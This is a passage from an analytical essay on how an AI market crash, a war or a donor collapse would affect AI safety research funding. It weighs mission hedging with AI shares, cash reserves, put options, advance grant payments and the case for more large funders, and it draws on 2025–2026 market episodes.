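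Donors pay for most safety research but not all of it, so a cut in grants reduces total funding by a smaller percentage. Based on the section on foundations, grants might fall by about a third in a severe crash. If donors pay for 64% to 89% of the work, as in 2025, and the rest is unaffected, total funding falls by 21% to 30%. Safety research would then shrink relative to AI development unless AI development slowed by at least as much.

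Safety teams inside AI companies would probably be affected too, because they depend on their employers' finances. If a company cut all its research by 40%, the ratio of safety to capabilities research would stay the same, but managers rarely cut evenly. A safety team whose work makes products more reliable, or helps to sell them to cautious customers, may be fairly secure, while one that studies dangers ten years away brings in no revenue. A company may also close a safety team when it isn't short of money, as OpenAI did during a boom with its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

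If an AI company went bankrupt, its safety researchers would lose their jobs and their access to its models, which researchers outside the company often cannot replace. Some would look for work at nonprofits that were also losing grants. A company that bought the bankrupt one might keep the capabilities researchers and let the safety researchers go.

Government institutes do not depend on share prices, and the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is so small that cutting it would save the government little in a depression. The main risk to the institute is political. Ellen's post on a market crash cites the American government's treatment of its own AI safety institute as a sign that governments can lose interest without a crash. In a war, governments might become more interested in AI and order their safety experts to help build weapons.

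These institutes could keep part of the field going for a few years, but they are too small to take in many researchers from elsewhere.

### A crash as an opportunity

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who wants to restrict AI companies, sees a crash as the best chance to do so. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Ellen argues that distracted executives who are short of money would struggle to resist new restrictions, while journalists turned against them and the public grew angry about the waste. Ellen would rather campaign during a crash than wait for a disaster caused by AI, because nobody knows when one will come and the technology would already be powerful by then.

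If Ellen is right, the effect on *C* could outlast the crash. If the three-year depression from earlier began when dangerous AI was ten years away at the normal pace, development at half speed would use up only 1.5 of those ten years, leaving 8.5. If new laws then permanently slowed development by 20%, the remaining work would take 10.6 years. Safety researchers would gain about two years, more than three times what they had lost in the depression.

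When Ellen wrote, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, and both it and Anthropic were losing more than $5 billion a year. OpenAI now loses that much in about six weeks, so it is still vulnerable. Anthropic is close to breaking even and would be much harder to weaken.

Several readers doubted that a crash would weaken the industry for long. One thought that Google had so much money that it would hardly be affected, and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. The big companies have less spare cash now than when that reader commented, but they could get it back by building fewer data centres. Another reader expected stronger companies to buy the failed ones, so that the researchers would only change employers, and saw no reason why people would use AI less. This reader gave a 25% chance of an industry-wide crash, and a 50% chance that spending on AI research would halve at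 some point before AI reached human level.

Ellen replied that investors' faith in one company depends on their faith in the others, so a failure at OpenAI would bring down other companies too. But Ellen conceded the point about cheap computing, and found it worrying. Researchers who no longer had to release products might use the idle chips to test new designs, and discover one that needed much less data and computing power. A crash would then reduce *K*, and safety researchers would have less time than the formula suggests.

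Campaigns also need money, and a crash would leave advocacy groups short of it just when politicians were most willing to listen. Todd expected the public to turn against people who had warned about AI, and Ellen agrees that they would face ridicule. Ellen proposes campaigning alongside artists, workers and others with their own complaints about AI companies, who would not need to persuade anyone that AI might become superhuman.

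Ellen's argument fits a crash that begins with disappointment about AI. It fits a war much less well, because a government that thinks it needs AI to win is unlikely to restrict AI companies.

### How the answer depends on the cause

A crash in AI shares would hurt AI development most, because the investors and lenders who fund its growth would have lost faith in it. Donors would lose heavily too, but they could choose to keep giving. A slowdown of 21% to 30% in development would be enough to offset a cut of a third in grants, and a slowdown that large seems quite possible if OpenAI ran out of money and the big technology companies stopped expanding. The sixth premise is therefore doubtful for the kind of crash Todd and Ellen had in mind.

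AI development would more plausibly lose less than safety research in a war that spares the chip factories. Governments would then have both the computers and a reason to use them, and AI development would have no loss to match the donors' losses. If grants fell by a third and AI development did not slow at all, safety research would lose 21% to 30% and gain no extra time to compensate.

If Taiwan's chip factories were destroyed, AI development could lose more than safety research after a few years. Development might continue at first on existing chips while safety grants fell, then slow sharply as the chips aged. Safety researchers would benefit from this delay only if their organisations had survived that long.

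A donor collapse without a depression would be worse than any of these for its size, because AI development would continue as before. If Coefficient Giving had stopped giving in 2025 and nobody had replaced it, safety research would have lost about half its funding, and dangerous AI would not have arrived any later.

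## Whether the exposure should be reduced, and how

Donors could protect AI safety research from a crash in AI shares by selling theirs while prices are high. But some donors keep their shares because they expect AI to be most dangerous if AI companies do well, and they want to be rich in that case.

### The case for keeping AI shares

Some foundations refuse to own shares in companies that work against their mission, and others let their managers invest without regard to it. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argues that a foundation may do better by owning more of such a company than an ordinary investor would, a strategy she calls mission hedging. If smoking increases, for example, a foundation that fights lung cancer has more work to do, but its tobacco shares have probably gone up and can help pay for it.

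Roth Tran's 2017 working paper of the same name sets out the model at length. A foundation chooses its investments, some event changes both their value and the amount of harm in the world, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Hedging can be worthwhile if a dollar does more good when there is more harm to reduce. This may happen because each additional bit of damage is worse than the last, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. It may also happen because the foundation's methods reduce harm by a fixed proportion. For example, a campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

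If *v* is the good that a dollar does and *W* is the donor's wealth, the good the donor can expect to do is

E[*vW*] = E[*v*] E[*W*] + Cov(*v*, *W*)

E is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. The covariance, Cov(*v*, *W*), is positive if the donor tends to be rich when money does the most good, and negative if the donor tends to be poor then.

Suppose a donor can hold either AI shares or cash, and a boom and a slump are equally likely. In a boom, dangerous AI is closer, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good as in a slump.

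| | Good per dollar | Wealth in shares | Good done with shares | Wealth in cash | Good done with cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 3 | 150 | 450 | 100 | 300 |
| Slump | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 2 | 100 | 250 | 100 | 200 |

Both donors have 100 on average, but the one with shares does 25% more good. The extra 50 is the covariance.

### When a catastrophe spoils the hedge

Now add a war that cuts the value of the shares to 20, while governments keep AI development going and *v* stays at 3. The donor with shares can then do 60 units of good and the donor with cash 300. If the war has probability *q*, the shares are still the better choice when

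250(1 − *q*) + 60*q* > 200(1 − *q*) + 300*q*

which is true as long as *q* is below 50/290, or about 17%.

That threshold depends on how the war affects AI. If it destroyed Taiwan's chip factories and slowed AI so much that *v* fell to 1, the donor with shares would lose less by being poor, and holding cash would be better only if the probability of war was above 38%.

The choice also depends on whether investors allowed for the risk of war. In the example they didn't, so the shares are worth less than 100 on average, and cash is the better investment. If they had, the shares would be cheaper today and 100 would buy more of them. Cash would then be the better choice only if the probability of war were above 62.5%. So a donor who sells because of a 20% chance of war is mostly betting that the market has underestimated the risk.

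A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, makes the same complaint about AI going badly in general, arguing that donations matter most in futures where AI goes wrong and that AI shares would probably collapse in those futures. It also gives the counterargument that a fall in AI shares most likely means AI has turned out less powerful than investors hoped. The hedge works in that case. Whether it works overall depends on which kind of fall is more likely, and on how much more valuable donations are when AI goes wrong.

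### Diminishing returns

The example assumes that the hundredth dollar does as much good as the first. In practice, funders pay for the best projects first. Suppose a donor has to give four times as much to do twice as much good. Without a war, the advantage of shares over cash in the example then shrinks from 25% to about 10%, and the probability of war above which cash is better falls from 17% to 10%.

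Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, assumes that returns diminish even faster. Under one such formula, doubling the money halves the remaining harm. Putting everything in shares then does as well as keeping everything in cash in the two-outcome example, because the harm from being poor in a slump cancels the benefit of being rich in a boom. The donor does best by keeping about 54% in shares and the rest in cash.

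Diminishing returns depend on the money available to the whole field. If the other donors have nearly all their wealth in AI, a new donor can do more good by holding bonds than by adding to the field's bet on AI. Funders with some link to Anthropic or OpenAI will probably provide most of the field's money in 2026. Even a donor who fully accepts Roth Tran's theory could reasonably sell AI holdings on the grounds that others have already hedged enough.

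Dickens also doubts that faster AI progress makes money more useful. Fast progress could leave too little time for any affordable amount of research to be enough, in which case a dollar does more good if AI progresses slowly. A donor who believes this should want to have more money in an AI slump, which makes AI shares the wrong investment.

### How closely AI shares follow AI progress

A hedge is useful only if its price rises with the danger it hedges against. Dickens looked for this relationship in data up to 2021. Across 66 industries, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its shares' returns was only 0.21, and 0.04 after subtracting market-wide movements. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, so an S&P 500 index fund would have been almost as good a hedge.

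Dickens compared mission hedging with borrowing money to buy a larger diversified portfolio at the same level of risk. Borrowing usually did better, and Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not shift more of their money into a hedge. The main exception was donors who could not borrow. Donors might also buy AI shares because they expect them to beat the market, but that is ordinary investing rather than hedging.

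The correlations are out of date. Before ChatGPT, chipmakers earned most of their money outside AI, and investors could not buy shares in a company like Anthropic, whose revenue comes almost entirely from its models. The link between AI progress and share prices is probably stronger now.

The alternative, investing with borrowed money, also looks bad in a depression. By Dickens's own figures, an investor who borrowed enough to raise the risk of American shares to the level in the model would have lost 96% between 1929 and 1932. Even a well-diversified portfolio with that much risk would have lost roughly 85% in the Great Depression and 70% in 2008. A donor worried about a catastrophe should not replace AI shares with investments bought with borrowed money.

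Mission hedging may also have become expensive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who push up the price of AI shares by buying them as insurance against AI taking their income. In the model, if each period carries a 1% chance of a sudden AI takeover of the economy, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. The possibility of human extinction weakens the effect, because nobody would survive to collect the insurance. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, and the doubling depends on assumed figures, such as how much income people would lose. If Chen is right about the mechanism, a donor who buys AI shares as a hedge is competing with millions of workers who want the same insurance, and should expect lower returns.

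*A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, an early paper in favor of the idea, named AI safety as one of the two most promising uses for it, because people who work on AI safety are often sure that it is among the most pressing problems. Hedging reduces a donor's flexibility. A foundation like Good Ventures, which also funds global health and pandemic prevention, would have less money for those causes whenever AI investments did poorly.

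### What happened to Bitcoin and AI shares in late 2026

In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. AI companies had told the agency that these advances, combined with progress in quantum computing, were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Bitcoin relies on cryptography to establish who owns each coin.

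When bitcoin fell to about $52,000 on 3 December, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 still rose slightly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled*. Two days later bitcoin briefly fell below $41,000. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, but said there was no immediate threat to the public. The price recovered to $44,600, according to the Chinese report *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (凤凰网, 2026). So most of the damage came from the official warning and from rumours, and the companies' statement calmed the market.

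For an AI safety donor with a cryptocurrency fortune, this is the opposite of a hedge, because bitcoin lost about 25% in a week after AI had acquired a dangerous ability, which presumably made safety research more urgent. The losses could become permanent. An analyst at the bank Standard Chartered estimated that about 2 million bitcoins are in wallets that would be at risk if someone could work out a private key from a public one.

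The test is imperfect. Bitcoin had already fallen from around $82,000 in early November to about $60,000 before the warning, so more than half of its fall in that period had other causes. Investors were nervous about higher interest rates, and within 24 hours exchanges closed out $4.48 billion of bets traders had made with borrowed money, which made the fall steeper.

Anthropic's shares reached a record at almost the same time, so their owners became richer as the danger grew. Cybersecurity companies did even better, with CrowdStrike rising 13.5% and Palo Alto Networks 14% on 3 December. Their shares would have hedged this particular danger well, and a donor can own them without owning an AI developer. Roth Tran similarly suggests that an anti-tobacco foundation could buy shares in a company that makes medical devices for smokers' diseases.

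AI shares had behaved as a hedger would want in November too. On 5 November they plunged and took the S&P 500 down 4.4%, partly because investors feared new regulation after the midterm elections, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Regulation that hurts AI companies may also slow dangerous AI. The donors lost money on a day when the world arguably became a little safer. (Advocacy groups might disagree that money mattered less that week, since a chance to pass new laws is when they need it most.)

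Both episodes fit the case for holding AI shares, and the December one counts against holding cryptocurrency for the same purpose, though two episodes can't establish a correlation. A donor who owns both and wants to reduce risk should probably sell the cryptocurrency first.

### The conflict of interest

A donor with billions in AI shares loses money if governments restrict AI. One reader of Todd's post on a possible crash compared such donors to climate campaigners who invest in oil companies. The reader worried about delay more than greed, because donors might put off selling while prices keep rising, and put off supporting a pause on AI until they had made another tenfold gain.

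The usual answer is to hold the shares in a foundation or donor-advised fund, so that the donor cannot profit personally. Moskovitz and Tuna did something like this with their Anthropic stake. The same reader replied that this removes only part of the problem, because most people would also like to be able to give away a billion dollars. This seems right, since a grantmaker whose budget depends on Anthropic's share price has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic even if none of its staff own shares.

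In 2024, Todd felt uneasy about the conflict but thought that avoiding it would cost too much. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would do ten times as well as the market, and a donor who had switched to an index fund would miss 90% of the final value. The biggest American technology companies now make up more than 30% of the S&P 500. If all of them count as AI companies, growing to 50% would make their shares do only about 1.7 times as well as the index, and the same donor would miss about 40%. Giving up a concentrated stake has therefore become much cheaper, although switching to an index fund now removes less of the conflict.

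Critics also object that investors help AI companies grow. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. A higher share price can still make it cheaper for the company to raise money, but Roth Tran's review of the evidence suggests that this takes enormous sums. In one model, investors who cared about pollution had to account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before it would clean up. For Anthropic, that would be about $300 billion. The money that Tallinn, Moskovitz and others invested in Anthropic in 2021 did go straight to the company, but they can't undo that by selling now.

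Roth Tran's full model includes the possibility that objectionable investments deter other donors. Most foundations can ignore this, because 64% of them received no donations in 2011. Coefficient Giving has to consider it, since it also directs money from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, some of whom may care what it owns.

### Selling enough to cover several years of grants

Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". Even for those foundations, it is a reason to own more AI shares than other investors do, but not to own only AI shares. A donor can hold enough cash and short-term government bonds to pay for the next few years of grants, and keep the rest in shares.

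The hypothetical donor in the section on wealth had $10 billion and gave $500 million a year. Setting aside five years of grants would take $2.5 billion, a quarter of the portfolio. That reserve would have outlasted the slumps that began in 2020 and 2021, but not those that began in 1911, 1929, 1972 and 2000, when shares took at least seven years to regain their old level. A donor who gives away 10% of a fortune each year would have to set aside half of it to cover five years.

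This protects grantees in a crash and weakens the hedge only modestly. The donor still becomes much richer in a boom, but doesn't have to sell shares at the bottom of a slump to keep paying researchers. The Packard Foundation began to diversify only after its shares had collapsed.

Some shareholders can't sell right away. Many of Anthropic's employees have to wait until spring 2027, and the OpenAI Foundation would need to find buyers for shares in a private company. In the United States, a donor who sells shares may also owe a large capital gains tax, while a charity that receives the shares and then sells them pays little or none. A donor who intends to give the money away therefore does better to donate the shares and ask the charity to sell them promptly.

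### Options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. A donor who owns shares can use put options as insurance, keeping the gains in a boom while someone else bears part of the loss in a crash.

The Black–Scholes formula gives a rough idea of the cost. For a $100 share that swings by 60% in a typical year, which was Todd's figure for Nvidia, and an interest rate of 4%, the right to sell the share in a year's time costs about $21 if the sale price is set at $100, $7 if it is set at $70, and $2 if it is set at $50. Real prices for the cheaper two would probably be higher, because investors pay extra for protection against disasters.

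Full protection is therefore unworkable for a donor who holds shares for decades, but protection against losing more than half looks affordable. In the earlier example, a donor who spent 2 on options to sell at 50 would have 48 after the war instead of 20, and would still have 148 in a boom. Cash would then be the better choice only if the probability of the war were above 23%, compared with 17% without the options.

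Investors often pay for put options by selling someone else the gains above a certain price. This would suit a donor who only wants steady grants, but it makes no sense for a mission hedger, who would give up money in the scenarios where it would do the most good.

One-year options also give little protection against a long slump. They pay once, and the next year's options protect the shares only from falling below their new, lower price. A war that closed the exchanges or bankrupted the sellers could also leave the donor unable to collect. Cash and bonds have some of the same problems in a nuclear war, but in most other catastrophes they are safer than options bought from a bank.

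### Paying grants in advance

Suppose a donor promises $30 million over three years, in equal instalments. After the first payment, the donor still bears the market risk on the remaining $20 million, and the grantee bears the risk that the donor will fail. Paying the full amount on the first day removes both risks. Ted Turner could not have spread his pledge to the Nuclear Threat Initiative over more years if he had already paid it, and ProPublica would have had all $5 million of its grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation before FTX failed.

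Even if ProPublica had been paid in advance, it might have had to return the money, as other FTX grantees did. Advance payment works best when the donor is honest and solvent, which is usually true in a market crash but was not true of FTX.

A donor who pays the whole grant up front gives up some control, because instalments would let the donor stop if a new organisation turned out badly after a year. A compromise is to move the whole sum into a donor-advised fund, keep it in government bonds and release it year by year. The donor can then no longer take the money back or lose it in the market, which protects the grantee if the donor's wealth falls, but the donor can still recommend a different recipient.

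Whoever holds the money has to keep it in safe assets. Epoch AI keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, perhaps for the same reason that donors do. An organisation that received three years of grants and invested them that way would only have moved the exposure from the donor's account to its own.

### Spending sooner

Money that donors have already spent can't be lost in a crash. With returns of 5% a year, a donor has to spend about 8% of an endowment's original amount each year to use it up in 20 years, or 13% to use it up in ten. Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending in 2023 was far below both rates.

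Compare two donors who each have 100, earn nothing, and lose half of what remains after five years.

| | Gives 5 a year | Gives 13 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Given before the crash | 25 | 65 |
| Lost in the crash | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| Left after the crash | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| Years of level grants left | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Total given in the end | 62.5 | 82.5 |

The fast spender gives a third more to research in total, but its grantees face a crisis little more than a year after the crash. Spending sooner therefore protects the total amount of research the field does but makes its organisations more fragile. It suits donors who expect dangerous AI within ten years, since research done after that may be too late. It works best for things that stay useful when the money stops, such as training people, buying computers or finishing a study.

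There is also a limit to how quickly funders can spend well. They have to find projects worth supporting, and organisations that double in size every year make mistakes. Lightcone's expansion before FTX collapsed illustrates the risk of growing too fast.

### Reserves

An organisation can protect itself by holding reserves, without waiting for its donors to change their investments. If its income exactly covers its costs and it then loses a fraction *d* of that income, it has to cover the same fraction of its costs from reserves each month. Reserves equal to *R* months of costs would therefore last *R*/*d* months. For example, an organisation with 12 months of reserves that loses a donor who gave 70% of its income can continue for 12/0.7, or about 17, months.

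| Lost donor's share of income | 6 months of reserves | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 70% | 9 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 96% | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |

The bottom row is close to the position of MATS, which received 96% of its 2025 donations from Coefficient Giving.

Cutting costs early makes reserves last much longer. If the organisation that lost 70% of its income immediately cut its spending by 30%, it would need reserves to cover only 40% of its old costs, so reserves equal to 12 months of those costs would last 30 months. In a depression, its other donors might also cut back. If they gave a third less and the organisation cut nothing, the same reserves would run out after 15 months.

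AI safety funding took two to three years to return to its earlier level after FTX collapsed. An organisation that got 70% of its income from one donor would have needed 21 months of reserves to go 30 months without that donor and without dismissing anyone.

Actual reserves are hard to compare. American nonprofits list their cash, investments and net assets in public tax returns, but net assets can include buildings, such as a half-renovated hotel, that cannot be used to pay salaries. They can also include money that donors have restricted to one purpose. Lightcone ran out of cash within a few months of FTX's failure, whereas ARC could set its FTX grant aside and keep working.

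Reserves cover less time as an organisation grows. One that saved a full year of spending and then doubled its staff has only six months left. The field's funding may triple in 2026, so reserves that looked prudent last year may now be thin. Reserves held in AI shares carry a further risk, because the shares could halve in value just as the main donor leaves. A year of reserves would then last under nine months if that donor had provided 70% of the organisation's income.

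Donors are often reluctant to pay for reserves, since another organisation could use the money for research immediately. If every nonprofit tried to save a year of costs at once, most of one year's grants would go into bank accounts. Funders could reduce the cost by keeping a shared emergency fund instead, as long as different organisations lost funding at different times. A shared fund would work well if Longview or Macroscopic failed, but it would save much less if Coefficient Giving did, because more than half the field's funding would disappear at once and replacing it for a year would take about $1 billion.

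### More large funders

Lewars would rather have two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big. He thinks a dominant funder is like the only buyer in a market. One of its staff, working from uncertain evidence, can decide whether an organisation survives. The funder's blind spots become the field's, and a scandal at the funder could harm everyone it supports.

He also argues, on practical grounds, that an organisation that judges grants of $100 million is rarely good at judging grants of $100,000 too, because they need different amounts of checking, different timetables and a different attitude to risk. That matches what happened in 2023, when researchers who needed small sums struggled even though Open Philanthropy still had billions.

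A second large funder would also know some of the same grantees. When FTX failed, other funders had to learn about hundreds of projects from scratch. A funder that already gives an organisation a fifth of its budget has seen its accounts and could decide within weeks whether to give more.

The main difficulty is finding people to run the new funders. Experienced grantmakers are rare, and new foundations might hire them away from Coefficient Giving. Grantmakers who all came from the same circle would probably make the same mistakes, but new staff from outside it might choose worse grants for a few years. Existing funders cannot expand without limit either. Lewars doubts that any large funder can more than double its grants in a year, which would limit Coefficient Giving and GiveWell to a combined total of about $2.8 billion in the next year. The Gates Foundation took roughly 25 years to reach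 its present level of giving.

When there are more funders, they also have to spend more time coordinating. Two may each fund the same project in full because neither knows about the other's grant, and applicants have to fill in more forms.

The unilateralist's curse is a more serious objection in AI safety, where a project can do harm, for example by publishing research that helps AI companies build more capable systems. If several funders can each act alone, a harmful project gets funded even if only the most optimistic of them approves it. Suppose each funder independently has a 5% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one does is 23% with five funders and 54% with 15.

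Having more funders also helps good projects, by the same arithmetic. If each funder independently has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, five funders would all reject it only 0.2% of the time. Real funders share information and opinions, so both effects would be weaker. Which effect matters more depends on how often AI safety projects do serious harm and how much good the neglected ones would have done.

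Lewars proposes countering the curse with a handful of large professional funders that share their views on projects. He expects fewer than 15, since there isn't enough money for a hundred. A lone funder has no peers to talk it out of a bad idea, but funders in such a group could agree not to fund a project that several of the others had reviewed and thought dangerous.

The new funders would do little, however, to protect grantees from a market crash. Those Lewars thinks could match Good Ventures are mainly Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is in AI companies. They would protect grantees far more if they sold enough shares in the first few years to cover several years of grants.
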